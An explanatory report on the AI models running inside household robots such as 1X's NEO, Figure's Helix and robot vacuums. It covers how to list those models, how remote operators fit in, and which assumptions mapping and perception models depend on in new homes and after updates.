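# The models inside a household robot, and how their assumptions are checked in new homes and after updates

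## What the models in a household robot do

A household robot senses a home and does physical work in it with some autonomy. The common ones vacuum floors, while more advanced ones have arms and hands and are intended for laundry, dishes and tidying. A household robot runs several models at once. A model is a program that turns an input into an estimate, a prediction or a movement. Engineers usually train it on data rather than write it rule by rule. For example, a cup detector estimates where the cups are in a camera picture.

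Every model rests on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for its past performance to predict its future performance. Suppose a cup detector found 98 of 100 cups in tests with opaque mugs on pale counters. An owner with similar mugs and counters can expect roughly the same result. But the 98% is a poor guide to how well the detector will find thin glass tumblers on black granite, because both the cups and the counter differ from those in the tests, even though nothing in the detector is broken. Checking a robot therefore requires knowing what each model does and finding the conditions it depends on.

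### One request, from speech to movement

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "put the cup in the dishwasher" to a two-legged robot with arms.

A speech recogniser, trained on recordings of people talking, turns the sound into text. The robot also needs a picture to work out what the speaker meant, because there may be three cups on the counter, one of them half full of coffee, and the dishwasher may be running. The usual tool for this is a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text. It either answers in text or passes an internal representation, a long list of numbers, to another model. Given the request and a picture of the counter, a VLM might answer "white mug beside the sink; goal: mug in upper rack, door closed". In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) expect off-the-shelf models such as Gemini 3 Pro and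 Grok 4 to do more and more of this work. They cite the humanoid maker Figure, which has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose.

The robot now needs to know where things are. Perception models find the mug in the image, trace its outline and estimate its distance. The robot locates itself with SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which means it builds a map of a place while working out its own position in it. A robot vacuum does this on its first run through a flat and afterwards uses the map to get back to its dock. The kitchen robot uses SLAM to turn "the dishwasher" into a spot on the floor to walk to.

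The robot then needs a plan that puts the steps in the right order. A robot that starts by picking up a mug in each hand, for example, has no hand free to open the dishwasher door. A language model or a VLM can write the plan, and so can an older kind of program that searches a hand-written list of actions and the conditions each one needs.

Some robots also have a world model, which takes an instruction or an action and predicts what will happen next, often as video. Given "tilt the mug over the rack", a good one would show the leftover coffee running out. 1X uses a world model more directly in NEO, its humanoid robot for the home. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the model first generates a short video of how the task should look, and the robot then converts the video into movements. Five seconds of movement take twelve seconds of computing, and the robot still does badly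 at pouring and drawing. 1X (2026) claims that the method works even with objects and surroundings that are new to the robot, but this is the company's own claim, not an independent result.

A policy is the model that maps what the robot senses, and usually an instruction, to the robot's next movements. For example, when the mug's handle is in view and the instruction is "pick up the mug", the policy outputs the next small motion of the wrist and fingers, then processes a new image. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a language instruction as input. The same VLA can therefore pick up the mug or the sponge depending on the instruction, while a policy without a language input might only fold towels.

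Any policy depends on the robot's embodiment, meaning its particular body, including its joints, hands, cameras and their placement. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have tendons, touch sensing and force control. A policy that learned to hold mugs with a plain two-finger gripper hasn't learned to use any of these features.

Last, the whole-body controller is the fast, low-level model that keeps the robot balanced and carries out the movements the policy specifies. As the arm carries the mug out over the open dishwasher door, the robot's weight moves forward, and the controller has to shift the hips back to keep it from tipping. A human operator can stand in for the planner and the policy, but the controller still has to handle balance, which needs faster corrections than a remote operator can give. In one press trial of NEO, a person wearing a VR headset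 directed all the robot's movements remotely, which is called teleoperation. NEO still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, SMARTmania reports.

### Versions, attempts and changed conditions

Makers keep changing these models after the sale. Each saved, fixed version of a trained model is called a checkpoint. If a robot downloads a new dishwasher policy on Tuesday night, that policy is a different checkpoint from the one it ran on Monday, even if the robot looks and sounds the same. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted when orders opened that 1X had promised NEO would gain abilities with every software update, so NEO owners should expect many new checkpoints.

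Test results apply to a specific checkpoint, and testers count them in rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task, such as moving a cup from the counter to the rack, that ends in success or failure. Testers need many rollouts to show that a robot is reliable. If a robot succeeds in 20 rollouts out of 20, under unchanged conditions, its true failure rate could still be almost 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a robot that moves ten cups a day would fail more than once a day on average.

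Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or calibrated on and those it now operates in. For example, a family might move from a flat where the dishwasher door folds down to a house where the dishwasher is a drawer, with a handle and a motion that the policy's training data may not have contained. Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time in the same home or robot, such as a film of cooking grease on the camera, a new set of mugs, or some slack in a finger joint. Someone can test the robot on the day of a move, but drift has no set date, so only repeated checks will catch it.

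### Separate modules or one network

Engineers join these parts in two main ways. In a modular design, perception, planning and control are separate programs, and each passes the next a result in a fixed format. For example, the detector might output a cup's position as 42 cm ahead and 10 cm to the left, with a confidence of 0.91. In an end-to-end design, one trained network takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out joint movements, without these intermediate results. In *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics*, Shinde (2026) calls the modular pipeline the traditional approach and argues that its hand-built connections often fail in messy surroundings. Many roboticists would agree, but Shinde works in marketing and his article offers no measurements for the comparison.

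A modular robot is easy to check because testers can read the message its detector sends to its planner. A tester can tape a cross on the counter, stand a cup on it and compare the detector's coordinates with tape-measure readings. If the robot drops the cup, the tester can tell from the log whether the position or the grasp was wrong. Replacing the detector doesn't change the planner's code, so part of the earlier testing still applies.

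The whole chain is harder to vouch for than a single module. If five modules each work 97% of the time and fail independently, the chain works 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the time. Independence is also doubtful in a home, where a dim kitchen can cause errors in both the cup detector and the robot's estimate of its own position at the same time. Each message between modules also leaves out information. For example, a cup's coordinates don't include whether it is wet or full.

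An end-to-end policy can respond to a wet cup if its training data contained enough of them. The obvious thing for a tester to measure is whether the cup ended up in the rack. If it didn't, the cause is hard to find because the policy gives no coordinates to check against a tape measure. The tester can only vary the light, the cup and the counter and run more rollouts until a pattern appears. Retraining is awkward too, because it can alter the robot's behaviour on tasks nobody meant to change. Shinde, who favours VLAs, concedes that they can be brittle when the lighting changes, the scene is cluttered or the sensors are noisy, and that the field has no widely accepted tests for them.

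Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a large pretrained network. They cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated rollouts, in which a pretrained model with further training matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks. The comparison tested pretraining, so it doesn't settle whether a robot should use separate modules or a single network. With this approach, a robot's laundry and dishwasher skills may come from the same pretrained model, and a flaw in that model could appear in both.

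Most products mix the designs. Figure's Helix, for example, pairs a large vision-language model, which interprets the scene and the task, with a separate fast policy. The two are connected by an internal representation that a tester can locate but not read. NEO has a learned policy that controls its legs and hands together, and it also has "no-go" zones, which are rooms the owner puts off limits. An owner can test this rule without understanding the network by marking the bedroom as off limits and then asking for something that is in it. The rule presumably depends on the robot's estimate of its position, in which case a mapping error would move the boundary.

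Combining models can make a robot perform worse, and tests of the separate models would probably miss this, so the combination needs its own test. The AI developer Anthropic had language models supervise a VLA that was controlling a robot arm. Newer language models were better at recognising when a proposed action would fail, but the combined system still did worse than the VLA running on its own. With earlier supervisors, the system lost most of the VLA's performance. The best current supervisors recover most of it, and the strongest gave a net gain on tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

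### Which robots are in homes at the end of 2026

Almost all household robots are simple. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before. Most are mass-market household machines, mainly floor cleaners. The same release reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids, for commercial and professional use, and says that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need teleoperation. Both figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not estimates for the whole industry.

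NEO is the general-purpose machine closest to ordinary buyers, but no source confirms that 1X has delivered one to a paying household. The company opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) said when it started full-scale production in California in April 2026 that it had sold its entire first-year capacity, over 10,000 robots, in five days. According to SMARTmania, buyers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit. The robots produced went to 1X's own laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", with employees first in line. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for deliveries to private customers. Late in 2026, the Swedish business site Dagens PS still found no confirmation that deliveries had begun, in *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner* (2026). 1X may have made a first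 delivery without announcing it.

For chores that NEO cannot yet do, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely. Light rings at the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected, and any rollout during that time is evidence of the employee's performance rather than the models'.

Other makers are further from home use. XPeng, the Chinese carmaker, plans to use its Iron humanoid in its own shops first and talks of it doing household chores in "one or two years", according to TechRadar's *Xpeng’s ‘human-like’ robot will hit homes in ‘one to two years’* (2026). Figure has tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes and reports that they completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

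### Which household tasks robots do reliably

Judging by ratings that Rivière and Denain made for Epoch AI, no household robot other than floor cleaners and lawn mowers is a product that a household could depend on without help. They rated the best robot for each of six household tasks on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning performance with new objects and in new places. Their scale has five steps: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. None of the six tasks got past the third step, validated in lab.

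| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Best evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use with the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's robot puts things away and makes beds, by its maker's account also in homes absent from the training data | Success at the first try |
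| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Figure's robot loads a dishwasher; Physical Intelligence's wipes counters and stores utensils | One robot that does the whole job |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A Unitree G1 humanoid waters plants, with spills and water on the leaves | Any trial with new plants or places |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Tesla's Optimus drops a bag into an outdoor bin | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
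| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Single skills, such as grilling meat or making a sandwich | A pasta dish, a salad, a new recipe learned from a few examples |

Rivière and Denain's assessment is independent, but it relies largely on demonstrations and figures from the makers. They ran no trials of their own, and they graded this material in February 2026, before Figure's trial in 30 homes. They argue that nobody should assume transfer unless a maker explicitly shows it. They apply this rule even to the most impressive run in the survey, in which a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. Napkins and towels for commercial clients are uniform, unlike a family's laundry.

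They consider transfer the main obstacle in homes, ahead of speed. Robots took two to ten times as long as a person at most of these tasks, but that matters little if the owner is out. A factory can keep a robot's surroundings fixed, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture, and no owner wants to retrain a robot each time.

Putting the cup in the dishwasher falls under kitchen cleaning. Figure's robot moved glasses, bowls and plates between the sink, dishwasher and cabinets, added detergent and started the wash, about 40% slower than a person. It did not handle forks or knives, and Figure had not shown it in a second kitchen. Another company, Sunday, claimed its robot could handle cutlery in houses that were new to it. Rivière and Denain found no test in which the dishwasher was already nearly full.

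## Listing the models in a particular robot

Anyone who checks a household robot first needs a list of the models it runs, but makers rarely publish a complete one. 1X's order page for its robot, *NEO*, lists two: Redwood, which moves the body, and a "built-in" language model, which holds conversations. But a spoken request to NEO passes through at least four models, so a tester relying on the page would miss at least two.

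### Tracing inputs to outputs

The specification sheet is a good place to start because it lists the robot's sensors and outputs. NEO has two fisheye cameras, four microphones, motion sensors in its limbs, and connections for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. Its outputs are 75 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), 44 of them in the hands, plus speakers and light rings at its ears.

The tester then follows each input forward and lists every program that transforms it. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) has enough detail to do this for speech. When someone says "get the door", the sound goes to a language model on a server, which infers what the speaker wants. A second model, called a sentence encoder, converts that goal into a list of numbers and sends them to the robot. Redwood combines these numbers with the camera images and outputs commands for the arms, hands and legs. A separate controller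 turns the walking commands into steps. The sentence encoder and the controller are the two models missing from the order page.

Tracing backwards from each output also turns up people who can control the robot, whom a forward trace from its own sensors would miss. Redwood can move NEO's right arm, but so can a 1X employee with a headset, or the owner, who can control the robot from anywhere with a phone app and a VR device. NEO also plugs itself into its charger, and the tester should ask whether Redwood or a separate routine does this.

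For each program on these paths, the tester records eight facts:

- its function, meaning what goes in and what comes out
- its version, with a date or checkpoint number
- its size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets
- its base model, if the maker started from an existing one
- its training data
- its update rate, meaning how many times a second it produces a new output
- where it runs, on the robot or on a server
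- who can change it

Some of these, such as the update rate, can seem trivial until something changes. Figure's *Helix*, which announced the company's first household VLA, describes a slow model that interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and a fast one that moves the robot 200 times a second. The fast model therefore always works with slightly old information. Figure trained it with the same delay so that training would match the conditions on the robot. If Figure later installed a larger and slower scene model, the delay would grow and no longer match the training, even if the fast model had not changed.

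"Who can change it" often has more than one answer. 1X can send NEO a software update or change a model on its own server. NEO's specification sheet also lists continuous "AI based" calibration, so the robot may change its own joint calibration between updates. NEO also stores information about the household, so its conversation can change while the language model stays the same.

The tester should note settings as well as models. 1X (2026) tested one of its policies on pulling a tissue from a box. The policy succeeded 30% of the time when it generated one plan per attempt, and 45% of the time when it generated eight and the robot carried out the best one. The trained model was the same in both cases. A success rate recorded without the number of plans would be of little use to the next tester.

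Each entry needs a source and a date. If there is no source, the tester should write a question for the maker in the cell instead of a guess, because later readers are likely to mistake a plausible guess for a fact.

### Ranking the evidence

For most of the eight facts, the evidence ranks roughly like this, from strongest to weakest:

1. Technical reports by the maker's engineers. These give architecture, size and training data, though only for the version they describe, and the maker chooses what to leave out.
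2. Model cards, which are short documents on one model's data, tests and limits. They are most useful when they carry the exact version number that the robot runs.
3. Licence notices. Many open licences oblige anyone who distributes a copy to include a notice, so the legal page of a robot's app can reveal a base model that the maker never mentions. It may reveal nothing about models on a server, since the maker doesn't distribute those.
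4. Software bills of materials, which list the packages inside a product. A list may include the program that runs neural networks and omit the networks themselves.
5. Teardowns. Opening the robot identifies its chips and cameras, which limits what it could run on board. It doesn't identify the models.
6. Network traffic. A tester can measure when the robot sends data and how much. Encryption usually hides the content.
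7. Press reports, which mostly repeat the maker and sometimes mix up versions.

How the sources rank depends on the question. Measuring network traffic on the actual robot is a better way to find out where a model runs than reading a year-old technical report.

Readers may also mistake a page for hardware evidence because of who published it. iFixit is a repair site known for its teardowns, but its page on NEO repeats 1X's specifications and contains no teardown. The page also converts NEO's carrying capacity of 55 pounds to 2.27 kg instead of about 25 kg.

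Documents from the same maker can differ too. 1X's press release on the policy from the tissue test described a robot "maintaining composure amid rapid environmental shifts". The company's engineers reported long computing times and left replanning during a longer task to future work. If a child moved the cup while the system was computing, the robot would presumably reach for where the cup had been. The engineers' account deserves more weight because it is specific and counts against the company's own product.

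### 1X NEO

Most of what outsiders know about NEO's models comes from the Redwood announcement and from 1X's *redwood mobility*, which describes the controller for NEO's legs. The table includes the remote operator.

| Component | Input and output | Size and base model | Training | Update rate | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-speech language model | Conversation in, user's goal out | Ask 1X | Ask 1X | Ask 1X | Server |
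| Sentence encoder | Goal in, list of numbers out | Ask 1X | Ask 1X | Probably once per command | Server |
| Redwood (policy) | Encoded goal, images, joint positions and forces in; arm, hand, walking and pelvis commands out | 160 million parameters; uses a pretrained vision network, unnamed | Teleoperated and autonomous episodes from NEO and EVE, an older 1X robot | About 5 Hz | Robot |
| Mobility controller | Movement commands and, on stairs, stereo vision in; walking, sitting, kneeling and climbing out | Ask 1X | Reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) | Ask 1X | Robot (inferred) |
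| Remote operator | Live video and sound in, movements out | A 1X employee | Ask 1X | Limited by the connection | United States |

1X made Redwood very small by the standards of current AI models so that it could run on the robot's own chip. To make up for the size, the company trained it to estimate where NEO's hands and the relevant objects are in the image. This part of the training included failed attempts, but 1X used only successful ones to teach Redwood which movements to make. The NEO training data came from 1X's offices and employees' homes, which is worth recording because an owner's home may look different.

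At 5 Hz, Redwood produces an output every fifth of a second. NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second, so it covers 28 cm between outputs. The controller can correct the robot's balance in that time, but if a cat runs in front of the robot, Redwood won't respond to it until the next output.

Redwood receives a goal only as a list of numbers from the sentence encoder, and 1X trained it on thousands of these lists. The two models therefore have to change together. If 1X put a new encoder on the server without retraining Redwood, "get the door" would reach the robot as unfamiliar numbers. A competent team would be unlikely to make this mistake, but a tester who finds that NEO has begun to confuse its commands should consider a mismatch between the two models as well as a fault in either one.

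It isn't clear where the language model runs today. In June 2025, 1X said it ran off the robot, and *1X's NEO humanoid gains autonomy with new Redwood AI model* (Oitzman, 2025) reported the same. The order page calls it "built-in", which may only mean that it comes with the robot. When production started in April 2026, 1X said that the Nvidia Jetson Thor computer in every NEO allows perception, reasoning and decision-making on the robot without heavy use of the cloud. A tester with a NEO could find out by cutting its connections and asking it for something. Switching off the home router isn't enough, because NEO also has 5G.

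Redwood's figures may also no longer apply, because the robot has a new computer. 1X published the 160 million parameters and the 5 Hz for NEO Gamma, an earlier version of the robot. A faster chip can run a larger model, and 1X may have switched to one.

#### The research policy 1XWM

In January 2026, 1X described a different policy, 1XWM, which uses a world model to choose movements. It has a separate table because nobody outside the company can confirm that it runs on the robots customers have ordered.

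| Component | Input and output | Size and base model | Training | Time per run | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | One camera image and a written instruction in; five seconds of video out | 14 billion parameters; base model unnamed | Web video, then 900 hours of first-person human video, then 70 hours of robot data | 11 seconds | Server, on several processors |
| Inverse dynamics model | Pairs of video frames in, robot movements out | Depth Anything, a model that estimates distance from images, with an added output network | 400 hours of robot data, including random movements | 1 second | Server (inferred) |

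The video model produces a plan, and an inverse dynamics model converts it into movements for NEO's body. The inverse dynamics model computes which movement would lead from one image to another. If the first frame shows NEO's hand beside a mug and a later frame shows the hand around it, the model outputs the joint movements that would bring the hand from the first position to the second.

The split helps a tester find faults, because the video is a plan that a person can watch. When asked to pull a tissue, the video model sometimes generated a video of NEO picking up the whole box. 1X found that movements based on bad videos almost never worked. Good-looking videos predict the outcome less reliably, because the real hand sometimes stopped short of or went past an object that the hand in the video had reached. 1X attributes these misses to weak depth estimates from a single camera view. A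 tester who kept both the generated video and a recording of the attempt could tell whether the fault was in the plan or in the movement.

1X had already used the name "1X World Model" in June 2025 for an evaluation tool that predicts how well a policy will do. An inventory entry that lists only "world model" is therefore ambiguous.

1X's pages differ on which policy NEO runs. The order page names Redwood, as does SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, 1X calls the world model NEO's "cognitive core" and invites people to ask NEO for anything. In August 2026, the newest work 1X listed among its research was still 1XWM.

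Redwood, or a successor to it, is more likely than 1XWM to be the policy for everyday chores. 1XWM needed several processors on a server and took more than twice as long to compute a movement as to carry it out, a delay that would make it poorly suited to tasks such as answering the door. The robot could also use both, with Redwood for familiar chores and 1XWM for requests that Redwood has no training for. No deliveries to paying households have been confirmed, so the tester has no customer's robot to examine. The inventory should list Redwood as probable and 1XWM as unconfirmed, and the tester should ask 1X in writing which models the robot uses.

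### Figure's Helix 02

Figure does not sell its robots to households, but it has described its models in more detail than most makers have. Its *Introducing Helix 02* lists three models, which the company calls systems. In this report's terms, System 2 is a VLM, System 1 is a policy and System 0 is a whole-body controller. Systems 2 and 1 together form a VLA.

| Component | Input and output | Size and base model | Training | Update rate |
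|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Scene and language in, internal representation of the goal out | Pretrained VLM, unnamed; size: ask Figure | Ask Figure | Slowest of the three; ask Figure |
| System 1 | System 2's output, head and palm cameras, fingertip touch and joint state in; targets for every joint out | Ask Figure | Ask Figure | 200 Hz |
| System 0 | Joint state, body motion and System 1's targets in; motor commands out | 10 million parameters | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, in more than 200,000 parallel simulations | 1,000 Hz |

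System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It gets no camera images, so if the robot steps on a loose rug while carrying bowls to a counter, System 0 can react only once the body starts to move unexpectedly. System 1 therefore has to keep the robot off the rug.

The table doesn't show where the models run because Figure doesn't specify this for Helix 02. The first Helix ran entirely on two processors inside the robot. Helix 02 may well do the same, but the tester should confirm this before relying on the robot during an internet outage.

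The first Helix is not a reliable guide to the other gaps either. Figure said that version's System 2, which started from an open-weight VLM, had 7 billion parameters, and its System 1 had 80 million. Sibnet's *Робот самостоятельно навел порядок в комнате*, a Russian news report on Helix 02, gives the same two numbers for the new version. They may still be right, but System 1 now controls the legs as well as the upper body and uses touch sensing and palm cameras that the old one lacked, so Figure had good reason to change its size.

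#### When the version number hides a new base

In September 2026, Figure presented Helix 2.5, which differs from Helix 02 more than its name suggests. Helix 02 started from a VLM already trained on images and text, Infobae reports. Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index, its own dataset of human behaviour.

This matters for anything the older model learned before its robot training. A robot with the first Helix chose a toy cactus when told to pick up "the desert item", and Figure credits that kind of understanding to the VLM's training on internet data. Helix 2.5 has no such VLM, so anything it has learned about cactuses and deserts has to come from Index, whose videos have text captions. Those may have been enough, but a tester can't assume so and should repeat every test that depended on general knowledge. Helix 2.5 may be better at things that people show on video but seldom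 write down, such as how to pull a duvet straight.

The entry "trained on Index" is incomplete without the date of the dataset. People around the world record chores through a phone app, and Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that 30 minutes of video arrive every second. That comes to about 43,000 hours a day before Figure filters out poor and duplicate clips. Two models trained on Index a month apart could therefore have learned from quite different collections.

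One version can also cover several checkpoints. Figure adapted a single Helix 2.5 base model to tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Each chore had its own additional training data and one fixed checkpoint for its test in 30 homes. A tester should therefore list the base model once and each adapted checkpoint under it. Figure's reported success rate for those homes applies to the adapted checkpoints. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and have had no independent peer review.

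Conversely, a model can change while its name stays the same. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure trained Helix to navigate using videos of people walking through homes, and still called the model Helix. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* later presented new skills that came from new training data, with no change to the architecture or the name. The checkpoint that tidies the living room is presumably different from the one that loaded the dishwasher, but a tester could confirm this only with a checkpoint number or a digital fingerprint of the model file.

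### Gemini Robotics and other supplied models

A robot maker can also get its models from another company. Google DeepMind, for example, develops Gemini Robotics for robots that other companies build. Version 1.5, from September 2025, consists of Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA that outputs movements, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that interprets scenes and plans steps. A robot could use the planner with a policy from someone else, so a tester can't tell from "runs on Gemini" which part of the work Google's models do.

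A supplied model needs two version entries, one for the supplier's release and one for the checkpoint that the robot maker produced by training it further. Suppose a maker adapts a supplied VLA to its own gripper with 50 hours of kitchen recordings. The supplier's model card would describe the model before that training. It could still list weaknesses that the adapted version inherits, but its test results would come from other robots.

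Both the supplier and the robot maker can change the model. If it runs on the supplier's server, the supplier may withdraw an old version, and the robot maker would then have to move to a newer one, perhaps on short notice. The tester should ask the robot maker which version is installed now and get the model card for that exact version. Version 1.5 is over a year old, and a robot sold late in 2026 may well have something newer.

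### A robot vacuum with an arm

A robot vacuum is simpler, and listing its models takes an afternoon. A few vacuums now have arms, such as Roborock's Saros Z70, which has a folding one for picking up light things like socks. The table is a template for a machine of this kind, which you can fill in from the maker's manual, app and privacy policy.

| Component | Input and output | Where it usually runs | What to look for |
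|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping (SLAM) | Laser or camera readings and wheel turns in; map and position out | Robot, with a copy of the map in the app | Manual: sensor type, number of maps. Privacy policy: where the maker stores maps |
| Obstacle recognition | Camera images in, labelled obstacles out | Robot | Manual: list of objects. Update notes: additions to the list |
| Voice control | Speech in, a command such as "clean the kitchen" out | Robot, the maker's server or a separate voice assistant | Manual: whether it works offline. App: linked accounts |
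| Arm control | Object label and position in, grasp and drop-off movements out | Robot (confirm with the maker) | Manual: permitted objects and weight limit. App: whether the arm is on |

The mapping program may contain no trained model. In a typical laser-based design, the sensor measures distances to the surrounding walls, and the program matches each new set of measurements to the map to work out how far the robot has moved. This is mostly geometry, so the entries for base model and training data stay empty. The program still needs a version number, because an update can change how it behaves.

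Obstacle recognition usually involves a trained network. The network might label a dark shape on the floor as a sock, and the planner then decides whether to drive around it or send the arm. A wrong label can cause more kinds of problems when the robot has an arm. A vacuum without one that mistakes a phone charger for a sock would bump into it or suck up the cable, but a vacuum with an arm might put the charger in the laundry basket.

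Voice control can add another company's models. If the owner links the vacuum to Amazon's Alexa, Amazon's models turn the speech into a command, and the vacuum's maker controls only what happens afterwards. Amazon can change how the robot responds to "clean under the table" without the maker doing anything. The tester can find out which functions need a server by disconnecting the Wi-Fi and trying each one: the start button, a spoken command, a scheduled clean and the arm.

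### The remote operator

When a 1X employee controls NEO, the employee in effect replaces the robot's policy, so the inventory should include them. 1X calls these booked sessions Expert Mode, and the owner gives the employee access by voice or phone. The order page describes the employee as able to "remotely supervise" the robot, but BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes employees taking over and operating it themselves. A tester's log should therefore record whether the employee was watching, correcting or fully controlling the robot, because a successful laundry load means something different in each case.

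Most of the eight entries have an equivalent for a human operator. The operator's inputs are NEO's two cameras and its microphones, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture. The blurring protects privacy but may make it harder to judge what a person nearby is about to do. The version is whoever is on shift. The update rate depends on the connection, so the same employee may be clumsier in a home with poor reception. 1X can change the operator at any time, while the owner decides when a session takes place.

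An owner with a VR device is a second operator and needs a separate row. Owners may have had no practice, and they can connect from anywhere, including places with poor Wi-Fi. 1X's blurring and scheduling rules for its own staff may not apply to them.

Operators also affect the models. SMARTmania reports that every Expert Mode session helps improve the AI model that NEO runs on. If operators tend to fold shirts in thirds, a later checkpoint might do the same. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that owners can opt out of contributing data. A robot whose owner opts out presumably still receives models trained on data from other people's homes, so its "training data" entry can change even if the owner shares nothing.

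Operators do more of the work for some of NEO's chores than for others. The Robot Report lists opening doors for guests, fetching things and turning off lights at night as jobs NEO should do from the first day. BGR's rule of thumb is that NEO probably can't do a task alone if it takes more than 30 seconds. By that rule, an operator would at first do nearly all the laundry and dishes, the chores people most want a robot for.

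The tester should ask the same question about demonstrations. NEO performed almost continuously at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2025. Oitzman reported that it was teleoperated, though visitors could easily have thought they were watching a test of the robot's AI. Figure states that its Helix 02 videos involve no teleoperation, which is useful to record, but as the maker's own claim.

### What outsiders cannot establish

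Even a careful inventory will lack some information that only the maker can provide. Changes to models on a server are the hardest to notice. If 1X replaced NEO's speech model, the software version on the robot could stay the same. To look for such a change, an owner could play the same 20 recorded requests to the robot every week and note any that it began to misunderstand. A new pattern of errors would be a reason to ask 1X about the model, but it wouldn't prove that the model had changed, because a language model can answer the same request differently from one day to the next, and NEO's memory of the household may also affect its answers.

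Some makers also don't name the base models they built on. Figure has not named the 7-billion-parameter VLM in the first Helix, and 1X has not named the video model under 1XWM. Suppose a care home buys robots from two makers so that one can cover for the other's weaknesses. If both makers started from the same open-weight VLM, the two robots might misread the same label on a medicine bottle. The buyer can't tell from the outside whether the robots share a base model, unless a licence notice names it.

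The share of work done by teleoperation is also unknown to outsiders, except that an owner can log the colour of NEO's ear rings at home and count the sessions. Only 1X has the numbers for all NEOs. If the company announced that its robots had folded 100,000 shirts, nobody else could tell how many of them Redwood had folded. A buyer with enough influence, such as a care provider ordering 50 robots, could ask for a contract that requires 1X to report the hours under remote control for each robot and each chore, and to give notice of every model change on the server.

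## What each kind of model takes for granted

Each type of model depends on different conditions, and a tester who knows how a type works can work out most of them even if the maker has published nothing. For example, any mapping program will struggle in a home where someone rearranges the furniture every day.

### Mapping and localisation

A SLAM program picks the position where the robot's sensor readings best fit its map. This relies on most of the robot's surroundings staying still. One moved chair does little harm because the walls still fit. But if the owner pushes a sofa and a bookcase half a metre along the wall of a small living room, most of the laser readings may come from furniture that has moved. The best fit could then be half a metre from the robot's true position, and the robot could hit the door frame on its way out.

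Places also have to be distinguishable. Two children's bedrooms of the same size, with the same beds in the same corners, give almost the same laser readings. If the program matches the second bedroom to its map of the first, it may merge them into one room and distort the corridor on the map to fit. An owner who then puts one bedroom off limits can't be sure which one the robot will stay out of.

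Most home robots also start from a known point, usually the dock. The program adds up the robot's movements from there and uses the map to correct small errors. This leads to the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone carries the robot to another place and its sensors don't register the move. Finding the robot's position is then harder than it would be with no starting estimate, because the program has to correct a wrong estimate that it rates as highly certain.

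Suppose a vacuum's program puts the odds at 999 to 1 that the vacuum is in the kitchen rather than the study. Someone then carries it to the study, where each new scan is three times as likely as it would be in the kitchen. Each scan divides the odds by three, so the vacuum steers by the wrong part of the map until the seventh scan, when the study becomes the more likely room.

Many localisation programs track a limited number of candidate positions, which bunch together as the estimate becomes more certain. If someone then carries the robot to the study and none of the candidates is there, no number of further scans will place it in the study. The usual remedy is to scatter some random candidates across the map when the readings fit the existing ones badly. A switch that detects the wheels leaving the floor also helps, because it can trigger a fresh search.

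A house move is a kidnapped-robot problem in which the new location isn't on the map. If the program always returns the best fit, it will place the robot somewhere in the old home. The error should be obvious in a house with a different layout, but a family might move to a flat with the same floor plan two floors up. The old map would then fit almost everywhere, and the robot would keep applying the old no-go zones, even if the nursery is now where the study was.

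### Object perception

A robot needs its camera's calibration to turn a spot in an image into a position in the room. The calibration describes the lens and the camera's place and angle on the body. If a knock tilts the camera by three degrees, the robot will place an object 60 cm away about 3 cm from its true position, which is enough to make a gripper close beside a mug's handle. The detector may still outline the mug perfectly, so someone checking its output on a screen won't see the fault.

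Perception models also depend on familiar lighting. A detector learns from training images what a plate's edge looks like under ordinary lamps and daylight. When low evening sun falls on a white plate on a white counter, both can come out pure white in the image, leaving no edge for the detector to find.

Many detectors can only choose from a fixed list of labels, and they divide their confidence among those labels. An object that isn't on the list can therefore get a listed label, sometimes with high confidence. A hearing aid on the bedroom floor might be labeled "small toy", and a tidying robot would then put it in the toy box. Newer detectors accept any word as a label, but they still search only for the words that a person or another program supplies.

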